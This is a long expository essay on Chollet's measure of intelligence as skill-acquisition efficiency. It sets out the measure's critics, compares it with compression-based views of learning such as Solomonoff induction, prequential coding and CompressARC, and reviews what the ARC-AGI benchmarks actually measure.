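A's priors and experience add up to only 500 bits, while S has 1,000. A can't have worked out the rest of S by computation alone, because when a deterministic system derives a program from its initial state and training data, those two together contain practically all the information in the program. A must therefore have found another program that works equally well, or guessed part of the answer. A deterministic system that did find S would need priors and experience adding up to about 1 or more, so its result could be no higher than about the generalization difficulty, however cleverly it used its data. This makes the ratio a less direct measure of clever learning than it first appears.

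To turn such results into a score, Chollet averages over the curricula that lead to the required skill, giving more weight to likelier ones. He then averages over all the tasks in the scope, after multiplying each task's result by a value that reflects how much the task matters:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × average over curricula of (generalization difficulty / (priors + experience))]

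The formula has two versions. One uses a fixed level of skill that is good enough for the task, and the other uses the highest level the system can reach. In both, a task contributes nothing if its generalization difficulty is zero, even when the system performs it perfectly.

### Which knowledge counts against a system

Chollet counts only two fairly abstract kinds of innate trait as priors. He leaves out reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, and other basic features of sensing and moving. Knowledge priors are assumptions about the world, such as the expectation that objects continue to exist. Meta-learning priors help people learn, and include general assumptions about cause and effect and the assumption that complicated things consist of simpler parts.

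A fair comparison has to account for knowledge priors, because a developer could otherwise raise a system's skill by adding more of them. But knowing how to learn is a large part of what the evaluator is trying to measure, so counting meta-learning priors against a system could penalize it for being a better learner.

The formula already partly accounts for this distinction. A general method of learning from feedback contains few bits about how to deliver parcels, so it hardly shortens the description of S. Other cases are less clear, and Chollet calls the boundary subjective. For instance, he lists the assumption that things are continuous in space and time as a meta-learning prior, but the persistence of objects as a knowledge prior. The classification can greatly affect the result. If an evaluator counted 400 of B's 600 bits as being about how to learn, B's priors would fall to 0.2 and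 its result would rise from 0.22 to 0.4.

Chollet takes his knowledge priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know at birth or learn very soon afterwards. His list covers objects and how they affect each other, agents with goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. He recommends that test designers state which priors a test requires and make sure it requires no others. Evaluators can't measure priors exactly, but they can try to give people and machines roughly the same ones.

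This requires the list to be right, and psychologists haven't settled what belongs on it. *On a measure of intelligence*, a discussion of Chollet's paper by the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024), cites research by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler that supports four core systems and suggests a possible fifth, for representing social partners. If people used such a system to solve a problem and the evaluator had left it off the list, the evaluator would underestimate their priors and overestimate how efficiently they learned.

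The way a test presents its problems can also favour human priors. Chollet's first puzzles use coloured cells on a two-dimensional grid, and some assume that objects influence each other by touching. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* replies that the visual world works like this but grids of numbers generally don't. It suggests that a plain list would be a more neutral format, since a grid suits human eyes. The post also expresses doubt that the mind contains anything like a prior, and describes priors as an awkward summary of what somebody believes.

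### Why measure AI against people

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment. Chollet thinks such a universal scale is neither practical nor useful, and that evaluators should compare AI with people on tasks that matter to people. He uses physical fitness as an analogy. Some people are clearly fitter than others and pick up new sports faster, but only within the range of things human bodies can do. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* extends the analogy to a fitness test at random positions in the solar system, where every person would score zero because nobody can do anything in outer space.

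Human thinking is similarly specialised. People have good intuitions about geometry in two or three dimensions but find even simple four-dimensional problems almost impossible. They can often see the shortest path that meets some conditions but are very bad at finding the longest, although the two problems are similar for a computer.

Chollet also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be better than others only on some range of problems. This is a good argument against a scale that gives every problem equal weight, but not against universal intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight and can therefore rank some agents above others.

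His practical argument is stronger. People can only design tests they understand, and they may not even recognise an intelligence that is good only at things that mean nothing to them. He concludes that a human frame of reference is necessary as well as legitimate.

One objection is that this builds human bias into the measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which looks for a definition that applies equally to people and AI, argues that using human intelligence as the standard makes learning a more precise criterion but also a somewhat anthropocentric one. For example, a machine that quickly learned to control chemical reactions no person could follow would get no credit for it if the scope contained only tasks familiar to people.

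Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, nevertheless praise the definition for largely avoiding human bias. They note that it doesn't require any particular skill, such as language or tool use, and that evaluators can compare how fast different animals acquire each one. Chimpanzees can learn sign language, but much more slowly than people, so Juliani and colleagues consider them less generally intelligent, at least in this domain.

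Both assessments are partly right, because the ratio applies to any learner but the scope of tasks doesn't have to be neutral. Sign language is a human invention, and a comparison that used only human inventions would favour people. An evaluator could keep Chollet's ratio and choose tasks suited to another species. The score would then measure efficiency on those tasks, with no reason to expect the same ranking.

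Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, keep Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but don't limit it to human tasks. They consider an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals, in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. This definition avoids using humans as the standard, but someone still has to decide how to count goals and worlds and how much weight to give each one.

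### A formula that nobody can calculate

Every term in the formula except skill and value depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can calculate the score. Gurevich adds that estimating the score isn't straightforward, because no program can estimate Kolmogorov complexity to within any fixed number of bits for every string. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* also objects that an evaluator would have to find the shortest of all possible solutions.

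Gurevich also objects that generalization difficulty depends on the choice of reference machine. Researchers often ignore this choice because it changes program lengths only by a limited amount, but that amount can completely change a ratio. Suppose 1 of a solution's 100 bits is missing from the best training-time program, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100. On another machine that needs a million more bits for every program, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that required very little generalization appears to require almost the maximum.

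This also affects comparisons between systems. A third robot, C, has priors and experience that add up to 0.4 and a generalization difficulty of 0.2, so its result is 0.5, half of A's. Adding another million bits to every length raises A's result to about 2,001 and C's to about 2,501. Generalization difficulty is now close to 1 for both robots, so C has the higher result because it used less information.

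Nobody would seriously choose a machine that adds a million useless bits to everything. The best defence is to agree on a simple machine with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts that this would work in principle. But choosing one is as hard here as it is for the universal prior. Agreeing on a machine would give the score a definite value, but the score would still not be computable.

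Gurevich finds the formalism unconvincing and points out that Chollet proves no theorems with it. However, he doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on it, and says that researchers often use this branch of mathematics as inspiration. On that view, the formulas are a precise summary of what an evaluator should consider. An evaluator can use them to see why a test should use unfamiliar tasks and limit practice, but not to convert an actual robot's training into a figure such as 0.4 units of experience.

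Researchers can replace the uncomputable terms with quantities they can measure. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) proposes a score called the g-index for systems that write programs to solve tasks. The score rises with performance and generalization difficulty, and falls as the system uses more training samples or computing power. This makes Chollet's definition usable, but the number of samples is only a rough substitute for experience in Chollet's sense, which doesn't count repetition.

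### Choosing the tasks and their values

Anyone who uses the definition has to choose which tasks to include, how much value to give each one and what level of skill is good enough. These choices can determine the ranking. Suppose one system gets 1.0 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on following conversations, and another gets 0.4 and 0.9. If both tasks have a value of 1, the systems average 0.6 and 0.65, so the second is slightly ahead. If puzzles have a value of 2, the averages are 1.1 and 0.85, so the first is ahead.

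Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes a similar point about definitions of AGI in general. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people to compare a system with, on which tasks or under what conditions, and these choices largely determine whether the system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones also observes that Chollet's measure, scales of performance and psychological profiles are three different quantities. More data about a system therefore can't settle which of them to use.

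Chollet makes the scope and the values explicit parts of his formula, so others can at least challenge them. Legg and Hutter's formula leaves less to the evaluator, since the reference machine fixes every weight. But Chollet's scope lets an evaluator concentrate on tasks that people care about, and someone who disagrees with that scope can recalculate the score with a different one.

The required skill level can also affect which learner counts as more intelligent. Chen describes one student who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90% of a subject, and another who starts slowly but is faster after that point. Chen concludes that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't need that assumption, because it counts the total information used to reach a given level. It can still rank the students differently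 at 80% and at 99%, and the definition gives no rule for choosing the right level.

Gignac and Szodorai raise the more practical problem that it isn't always easy to tell whether a system has generalized. They would rather require that a task be new to the system. This is easier to explain, but it replaces a matter of degree with a yes-or-no question. A puzzle can be new in its details but very familiar in its general form, and Chollet's generalization difficulty is meant to measure how new it is.

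### Leaving out the cost of computing

Chollet's ratio includes information but not computing power. A robot with almost no priors could see a few examples and then test every possible program, from the shortest upwards, until it finds one that fits them all. If that program also works in the evaluation, the robot has learned from very little data, and its ratio is the same whether the search took a second or a century.

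Chollet names computing power, time, energy and risk as other factors that a definition of intelligence could include, but he considers information efficiency the most useful focus for current research. Legg and Hutter also left computing power out of their measure.

Leaving computing out of the score matters more when developers can make up for poor learning with extra computing. Pfister and Jud argue that OpenAI's o3 model did well on Chollet's puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations. They don't accept this as a basis for general intelligence, because it works only if the right operations are already available. A score that included the amount of computing used would show how much searching the model needed. In principle, the operations should count as priors under Chollet's definition, but an evaluator can count them only if they can find out what the operations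 are.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and then combines them in a single measure, the number of actions. It describes this decision as opinionated. The number of actions reflects data and risk fairly well, since a player that takes fewer actions sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose. It reflects computing power much less well, because a system can simulate a million possible futures before it makes one move.

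*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure to living things by adding the data, energy, time and physical development that learning requires. It also considers how well the organism stays alive while it learns, so an animal that mastered a skill quickly but starved in the process would not count as a success. These additions make the measure more realistic, but someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many joules of energy are worth one bit of experience. Different weights would produce different rankings.

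### Capacity and rate of learning

The most basic objection is that intelligence may not be a rate. In Gurevich's article, which is a dialogue, one speaker says he always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. Gurevich himself doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that it is one sign of intelligence.

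Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve new goals using perception and thought. They object that learning is only one of many parts of human intelligence. The model of human abilities they use also includes reasoning, working memory, visual ability and mental speed. Someone might solve an unfamiliar logic problem at the first attempt, with no chance to improve through practice.

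Chollet's definition can cover this case if the evaluator treats reading the problem as the training and solving it as the evaluation. The solver has then turned very little experience into a correct answer. But describing all thinking as learning makes the definition less distinctive and makes it harder to tell whether a high score comes from good learning, memory or reasoning.

Chen cites evidence that children learn better than adults, and argues that Chollet's definition therefore implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Adults may still learn many new things faster than children, because they can use what they already know. Chollet's formula counts that knowledge as priors, which makes the result even less favourable to adults. People who consider a competent adult more intelligent than a quick child will see this implication as a serious flaw, but those who want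 to measure potential may accept it.

The difference between a capacity and a rate is clearest when learning has stopped. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) proposes measuring the useful information a system gains per unit of energy it uses. A trained system that is no longer learning has zero efficiency by this measure, but Djordjevic doesn't conclude that its intelligence is zero, and so measures capability separately.

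In a small example, Djordjevic compares an agent that learns a rule with one that memorises every combination it sees, including an irrelevant detail. Both always make the right choice in training. The rule learner needs a third less energy, according to an estimate of the theoretical minimum. It also handles all the environments in a wider test, while the memoriser handles 54%. The more efficient learner is also the more capable agent in this example, but a system might learn slowly and wastefully for years and still end up able to handle a very wide range of problems.

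Chollet's formula measures the whole learning process from the start of training, so a system that has finished learning does not score zero. But the formula does not score the finished skill program itself. That is reasonable for a researcher trying to build better learners. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program, however, mainly needs to know which one diagnoses patients better, including patients unlike those in its training data. The amount of information the developers used matters to the hospital only as a clue to how the program will handle unfamiliar cases.

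Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed a theory of "educability", what he thought of the definition. Valiant accepted that Chollet has a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since no single model is likely to match the broad everyday idea of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his model does, and writes that many definitions may be valid in different contexts. He isn't offering the "one true" definition or expecting broad agreement, but wants his to direct research towards flexible AI and provide a basis for new tests. A low score on his measure is therefore evidence that a system learns inefficiently, and someone who defines intelligence as capacity can accept that evidence and still call the system intelligent.

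## Whether compressing past data amounts to learning efficiently

Chollet and the compression tradition seem to disagree about what prepares a learner for new situations. Solomonoff's theory gives the most weight to short explanations of past data, and a predictor that does this ends up predicting almost as well as if it knew the true source. Chollet writes that preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression". He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most candy so far. The child would be badly educated, because games and lessons that bring no candy now may be useful later.

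Both claims can be true, because they are about compressing different things.

### Three points on a line

In Chollet's main example, a learner has to label points on a line as True or False. During training it sees that −0.75 is False and 0.15 is True. In the evaluation it has to label −0.1, and the correct label is True.

One of the shortest programs that fits the training points is "True if x is greater than 0", but it mislabels −0.1. A second program is longer because it stores both training points. It gives any new point the label of the nearest one, so it labels −0.1 correctly, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the True point and 0.65 away from the False point.

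Storing the points doesn't guarantee a better answer. With two points in memory, the second program behaves like the rule "True if x is greater than −0.3", because −0.3 is halfway between them. If the correct label for −0.1 had been False, the short rule would have been right and the second program wrong. So the example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that longer programs usually do better.

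The advantage of keeping the data is clearer when the learner has to revise its rule. Suppose it learns that −0.1 is True. If it kept only the short rule, it can infer that a threshold of 0 is too high but not how far to lower it, and it might switch to calling every point True. The original points would let it place the threshold between −0.75 and −0.1. Chollet argues that generalizing requires reinterpreting a task when new data arrive, so a learner needs to keep details that seemed useless at first.

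### Policies, data and mixtures

Chollet's claim is about the shortest policy, meaning the shortest program that responded correctly to past situations. Such a program can leave out anything that didn't affect those responses, whereas a lossless compressor has to keep enough to reproduce the data exactly. Someone who compressed both training points could recover them from the file and look for a new rule, so the objection about lost details doesn't apply to lossless compression of everything a learner has observed. But a learner that predicts using only the shortest description of its data can still choose the wrong threshold.

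Solomonoff's predictor avoids relying on one rule by keeping every program that fits the data. Suppose five rules fit the training points. One has a threshold of 0 and takes 4 bits, and the other four have thresholds of −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 and take 6 bits each. The first rule has a weight of 1/16, and the others have weights of 1/64 each, which also add up to 1/16. A learner that had committed to the shortest rule would be certain that the label at −0.1 is False. If these five rules were the only candidates, the mixture would instead give True a probability of one half. Encoding the correct label, True, would take 1 bit, and the mixture would then drop the first rule.

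The theory gives the shortest explanation more weight than any other, but several longer ones can together count for as much or more. It therefore doesn't justify trusting the shortest explanation alone.

### What Solomonoff's theorem guarantees

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, states the convergence theorem for this mixture. Let μ be the true source of the data, which can be any computable probability distribution, and let M be Solomonoff's predictor. Then

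Σₜ E[ Σₐ (√M(a | past) − √μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The inner sum measures the error at a single step. For every possible next symbol a, it takes the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities and squares the difference. E is the average over all the data the source might have produced. The outer sum adds the errors over infinitely many steps, yet the total never exceeds about 0.69 times K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the source. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero.

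The theorem guarantees much less about small samples. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, so the total error is at most 69.3. A predictor that gives both symbols a probability of one half makes an error of 0.59 at each step, so it could continue for 118 steps without exceeding the bound. For a task with 50 symbols, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions than a coin toss. K(μ) also depends on the reference machine, which matters most when there is little data.

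The guarantee holds on average, so the predictor can do worse on a particular sequence. It also doesn't limit when the errors occur. If the data follow one pattern during training and another during evaluation, the true source includes the change, and the predictor may make many of its errors just after it. Chollet's evaluation would measure those errors, so a learner can fail it despite having a small total error over an endless sequence.

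### How the amount of data changes the shortest description

Even when the model's own length is counted, the shortest description of the data can depend on an unreliable clue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) discusses the task of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Water in the background is an easy clue, but it fails when a duck stands in a field. The bird's own features are more reliable but harder to learn.

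Suppose a model of the background takes 100 bits to describe, and encoding the labels with it takes another 0.5 bits per photograph. A model of the bird's features takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus 0.2 bits per photograph for the labels. With 1,000 photographs, the background model gives the shorter total description, at 600 bits compared with 1,200. The totals are equal at 3,000 photographs, and by 10,000 the model of the bird's features gives the shorter one, at 3,000 bits compared with 5,100.

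Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks change which clues they rely on in this way. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5, and the colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. Over a range of such experiments, the dataset sizes at which the networks changed clues correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the shortest description changed.

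More data didn't always make the networks more reliable. In some experiments, the images also carried small watermarks, with a different set for each environment. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but using them meant memorising many patterns. The networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on much more. This helped on similar images but could fail in an environment with different watermarks.

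This supports Chollet's warning in a setting where the length of the model's description counts. Compression can favour a shortcut when there are too few data, and a detail that happens to be useful in the training environments when there are plenty. Data from those environments alone may not be enough to tell which clues will still work elsewhere.

### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2023) responds differently in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, arguing that a learner should choose the hypothesis that fits the data and rules out as little else as possible, whatever its length. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of statements in the learner's language that are consistent with it, meaning that they contain everything it asserts. "All things are blue crabs" is short but far from weak, because it contradicts almost everything else one could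 say.

Bennett's formal example has six possible statements, each made of several letters, and a task for which two of them are correct. The hypothesis "z" is one letter long, and only the two correct statements contain it. The hypothesis "j and k" is two letters long and covers the same two statements plus two that are still untested. Of the hypotheses that fit the task, "z" is the shortest and "j and k" is the weakest. If one of the untested statements turns out to be correct, only the weaker hypothesis covers it.

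The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A known task can be part of many larger ones, each with a different set of additional correct answers. Every additional answer that a hypothesis allows doubles the number of larger tasks it can fit. Of the hypotheses that fit the known task, the weakest allows the most answers, so it is the most likely to fit the larger task too.

Bennett also compared the two rules on binary arithmetic. Each correct example was a string of four input bits and four output bits, so there were 16 for addition and 16 for multiplication. A program received some of the 16 strings for one operation and chose a hypothesis. It then had to restore one missing bit in every string, including those it hadn't received. The table gives the share of trials in which it restored all 16 correctly.

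| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The fivefold difference is between success rates of 5% and 1%, so it is based on few successes, and the difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 examples are much more convincing.

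These results are still weak evidence against Solomonoff's theory. The program measured length in a small logical language that described the eight bits using "and", "or" and "not". Addition can take a long formula in that language but only a short instruction in an ordinary programming language, so the shortest hypothesis might have done better with a different reference machine. The experiment also tested a single shortest hypothesis, while Solomonoff's predictor uses a mixture of hypotheses.

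The main disagreement is over Bennett's assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff's prior gives simple sources higher probability, and someone who accepts that prior has no reason to accept Bennett's conclusion. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and concludes that no rule for choosing hypotheses learns from fewer examples than choosing the weakest, which is closer to Chollet's concerns. The experiment used arithmetic, though, which is not a task picked at random, so it gives some reason to think that weakness is useful even where the proof's assumption fails.

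### Counting the bits used while learning

Compression comes closer to Chollet's idea when the code length covers the whole process of learning. A prequential code does this by predicting each item with a model trained only on the items before it:

prequential code length = Σᵢ −log₂ p(item i | items 1 to i − 1)

Suppose two learners see the same four items, and both end up needing 1 bit per item.

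| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 8 bits |
| Slow learner | 4 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 12 bits |

The final loss is the same for both learners, but the total number of bits is 4 higher for the slow learner. This total is the area under the learning curve when bits per item is plotted against item number.

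Subtracting the final loss from every item leaves 4 bits for the fast learner and 8 for the slow one. Marty and colleagues use this remainder to estimate the length of the learner's final model. By this measure, a model is simple if the learner can acquire it quickly, so description length measures learning speed.

Chollet's measure of experience treats slow learners similarly. In one of his examples, a fast learner absorbs what it needs in the first ten steps of training, while a slow learner needs another 90. Only the first ten steps count as experience for the fast learner, but all 100 count for the slow one.

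*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used prequential coding to test whether large networks compress their training data. One experiment used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The sender and receiver both had the 50,000 training images, and the sender had to transmit the labels.

| Method | Bits needed for the labels |
|---|---|
| Treat all ten categories as equally likely | 166,000 |
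| Send the trained weights first, at 32 bits each | more than 428 million |
| Variational code, which sends the weights imprecisely | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 45,300 |

Transmitting the weights makes the second method's message thousands of times longer than it would be with no model. The prequential code avoids this because the sender never transmits the weights. The network that gave the best prequential code also classified 93% of new images correctly, compared with about two-thirds for the network that gave the best variational code.

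The prequential code length also distinguishes learning from memorising. A large network can memorise random labels and reach a very low final loss on the training data. But random labels are as incompressible as coin tosses, and the prequential code can't compress them either. The coder has to predict each label before seeing it, and the labels it has already memorised don't help it predict the next one.

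However, poor early predictions can keep a learner's total code length high long after it has improved. One of Blier and Ollivier's larger networks was predicting new CIFAR10 labels better than chance after 1,000 images, but its early predictions were so poor that its total remained worse than chance until about 5,000. They reduced this problem by letting the coder switch between models, so that a simpler one could handle the first images.

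Jack Rae, then a team lead at OpenAI, made a broader case for compression in a February 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI". According to the abstract, published by Fu (2023) in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Rae argued that models learn more fundamental and general capabilities from their source data when they compress it better. The abstract also describes large language models as state-of-the-art lossless compressors. That description is easier to defend with a prequential code than with a code that must include hundreds of billions of weights.

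In Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, improvement in compression also matters in itself. An agent receives an internal reward for compression progress, which is the number of bits it saves by re-encoding its past observations after learning something. If 1,000 observations took 900 bits before a lesson and take 600 afterwards, the reward is 300. The agent gets no reward for random noise, which it can't learn to compress, or for familiar patterns, which it has already learned to compress. It therefore has a reason to look for situations it can learn from, unlike a compressor working on a fixed file.

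### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can learn at two speeds. Training changes their weights slowly over an enormous amount of text. A trained model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) shows that the usual training objective rewards this second kind of learning. A model predicts each token in a sequence from the ones before it, so its loss over the sequence is exactly a prequential code length. The weights act as the learning algorithm, and the model's internal activity represents what it has learned from the sequence so far. Training on many different sequences therefore favours weights that let the model learn quickly from a new sequence.

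They compared this objective with one that only rewards fitting the past. Two networks of the same design read a set of examples, then one had to predict new examples and the other had to reproduce examples it had already seen. The tasks included fitting straight lines, fitting combinations of sine waves, and working out the secret code in the game Mastermind.

The network trained to predict unseen examples generalized better on every task when there were few examples, and the two networks did equally well when there were many. In a test with 15 noisy points, the network trained on past examples produced needlessly complicated curves, while the other network's curves stayed closer to the true one. This is good evidence that fitting past examples and preparing for the next one are different aims, as Chollet says, but it also shows that preparing for the next one can itself be a form of compression.

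*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that, in the ideal case, such training would produce a model that behaves like a mixture of all the tasks in its training data. The model would give more weight to common tasks and adjust this weighting as it reads. On average, no other predictor could adapt to those tasks from fewer examples. Compressing a large body of past data therefore does create an efficient learner for tasks drawn from that range.

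The guarantee doesn't extend to other tasks. In one experiment covered by the review, Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, closely matched the ideal predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. They failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although the exact mixture method still predicted those well.

Elmoznino and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4, a 2023 model. On Mastermind, it did much worse than a small network trained on many games, and also worse than a baseline that based its predictions only on how often each answer had appeared in the examples. Newer models are far more capable, so this is little evidence of what they can do. But GPT-4 had compressed a huge amount of text and still learned a simple new game poorly.

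### Where code length and Chollet's measure still differ

Prequential code length counts unpredictable detail that Chollet's measure ignores. Suppose every item in the four-item example also contains five random coin tosses. Each learner then needs 20 more bits, so the totals rise from 8 and 12 to 28 and 32. The slow learner still needs 4 bits more than the fast learner, but that is now 14% more instead of 50%.

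Subtracting the final loss removes the noise, but it would also make a learner that never improves look the most efficient. If a learner needs 4 bits for every item from start to finish, the subtraction leaves zero. An evaluator therefore also has to consider how good the final model is. Chollet's formula accounts for this by including skill.

A compressor usually works through one long stream and can use anything it learned earlier, whereas Chollet's formal model averages over many tasks and returns the system to its initial state before each one. He mentions that the model could be extended to lifelong learning. An evaluator could also measure code length on many separate tasks, resetting the compressor before each. The total would still not include generalization difficulty, so a learner could score very well on tasks with repetitive items without having to generalize much.

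Prior knowledge causes the largest difference. Suppose a third learner has studied the subject before and needs only 1 bit for each of the four items. Its total is 4 bits, half that of the fast learner, although it learned nothing during the test. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a complete description of the data must also include the learning algorithm. If describing the third learner's initial state takes 10 more bits than describing the others', its adjusted total is 14, the worst of the three.

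Even this adjustment differs from Chollet's. It would count all of a pretrained language model's weights against the model, while his formula would count only the information they contain about the task.

### Compressing a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied compression to puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark Chollet designed to measure intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver must then produce the output for one more input. Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, starts with a randomly initialised network for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle.

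It treats the puzzle as data to compress, with the missing grid left blank. Many programs can print the known grids correctly and put something in the blank. A program that lists the known grids can put anything in the blank, but it is long. A program that generates the outputs from the hidden rule can be much shorter, and it will probably apply the same rule to the new input. The shortest program is therefore likely to fill the blank correctly.

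Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a neural network with 76,000 weights. The network turns a set of random numbers into probabilities for the colour of every cell. CompressARC then adds the number of bits needed to specify useful inputs, in place of purely random ones, to the number needed to correct the network's predictions for the known cells. It adjusts the weights and inputs 2,000 times to reduce this total, then takes its answer from the prediction for the blank grid.

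In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on whether it is above, below, left or right of the centre. After 50 steps, CompressARC had put the blue lines in the right places. By step 350 it was giving the boxes at the sides the correct colours, though it still coloured over the lines and its output for the middle was still uncertain. Liao and Gu then found that only four of the 18 parts of the network's input still carried information. Those four represented the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person might write down the rule.

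CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists it as the third-place paper and reports a run time of about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. A network trained on many ARC puzzles reached 40.3%, and large pretrained models have scored much higher.

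The result shows that compression can produce a new skill from very little experience. CompressARC also avoids the mistake in Chollet's example of the points on a line, which is to find the shortest rule for past data and then apply it unchanged. It compresses the new input along with the past data, so the new input can affect which rule it finds.

CompressARC has no pretraining, but it has considerable priors. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that, by default, it treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle as equally likely. They gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and improved the design with help from the training puzzles. Under Chollet's formula, the relevant parts of this design would count against the system. The design also limits what CompressARC can solve. In one puzzle, it continued a pattern correctly for a short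 distance and then had to guess, because its operations don't extend patterns over long ranges.

CompressARC also doesn't minimise a full description length, because its two loss terms leave out the network's weights, which it fits to each puzzle too. Listing eight 10-by-10 grids in ten colours takes fewer than 2,700 bits, while the weights would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each. Under a strict count, the list would therefore be the shorter description, but it doesn't predict the missing grid. The comparison with the standard image network doesn't show how much of the success is due to compression, because that network lacked both the special design and the compression objective. A fairer test would be to train CompressARC's own network on the same puzzles without the penalty on its inputs.

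## What the ARC-AGI tests measured, 2019 to 2026

Chollet published his definition in 2019 with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Nobody can calculate the formula in his definition, so he used the share of puzzles a system solves as evidence of how well it learns. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule and comes with about three examples of that rule. The solver should need only Core Knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and space.

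### How a grid puzzle works

An ARC-AGI-1 grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. In a made-up example puzzle, each input grid shows several grey shapes on a black background. In the output, one shape is red and the others are gone. The solver has to work out which shape remains.

In the first example, the shapes have two, three and five cells, and only the five-cell shape stays in the output. It is also the tallest and the furthest left, so the rule could depend on size, height or position. In the second example, the shape that stays is again the largest and tallest, but it is on the right, which rules out position. In the third, a flat bar of six cells stays and a column of four disappears, which rules out height. The remaining rule is to keep the largest shape. The solver then receives a new input and has to draw the whole output, with every cell correct.

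This takes no reading or schooling, but the solver has to see touching cells as one object and compare numbers. Random guessing won't work, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 10-by-10 grid. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the solver found a rule that fits. It is weaker evidence of how the solver found the rule, because someone who has practised on thousands of puzzles may already have "keep the largest shape" on a list of rules to try.

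### What the score leaves out

In Chollet's formula, a system's result on a task is its skill multiplied by the generalization difficulty and divided by the sum of its priors and experience. ARC-AGI-1 measures only skill. It holds experience on the task roughly constant by giving every test-taker the same few examples. Its designers try to do the same for priors by limiting the puzzles to Core Knowledge. They never calculate generalization difficulty, but they try to keep it high by making each puzzle unique and hiding the final test set.

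The test also doesn't measure how much relevant knowledge a system starts with. Suppose two systems each solve 80% of the puzzles, with an experience of 0.2 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If the first has priors of 0.2 and the second has priors of 0.8, the formula gives them 1.0 and 0.4, while the test gives both 80%. The extra knowledge could come from text on the internet, practice on similar puzzles or operations that programmers wrote for grids.

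Hernández-Orallo criticises the ARC-AGI tests for not using the formal theory. In his C-test, the tester calculates the difficulty of each item from Levin complexity before anybody attempts it. The ARC-AGI designers check difficulty by giving the tasks to people, and no score depends on a value of K. Someone who had never seen the formula could have built much the same test by following the advice to use unfamiliar puzzles, few examples and little background knowledge.

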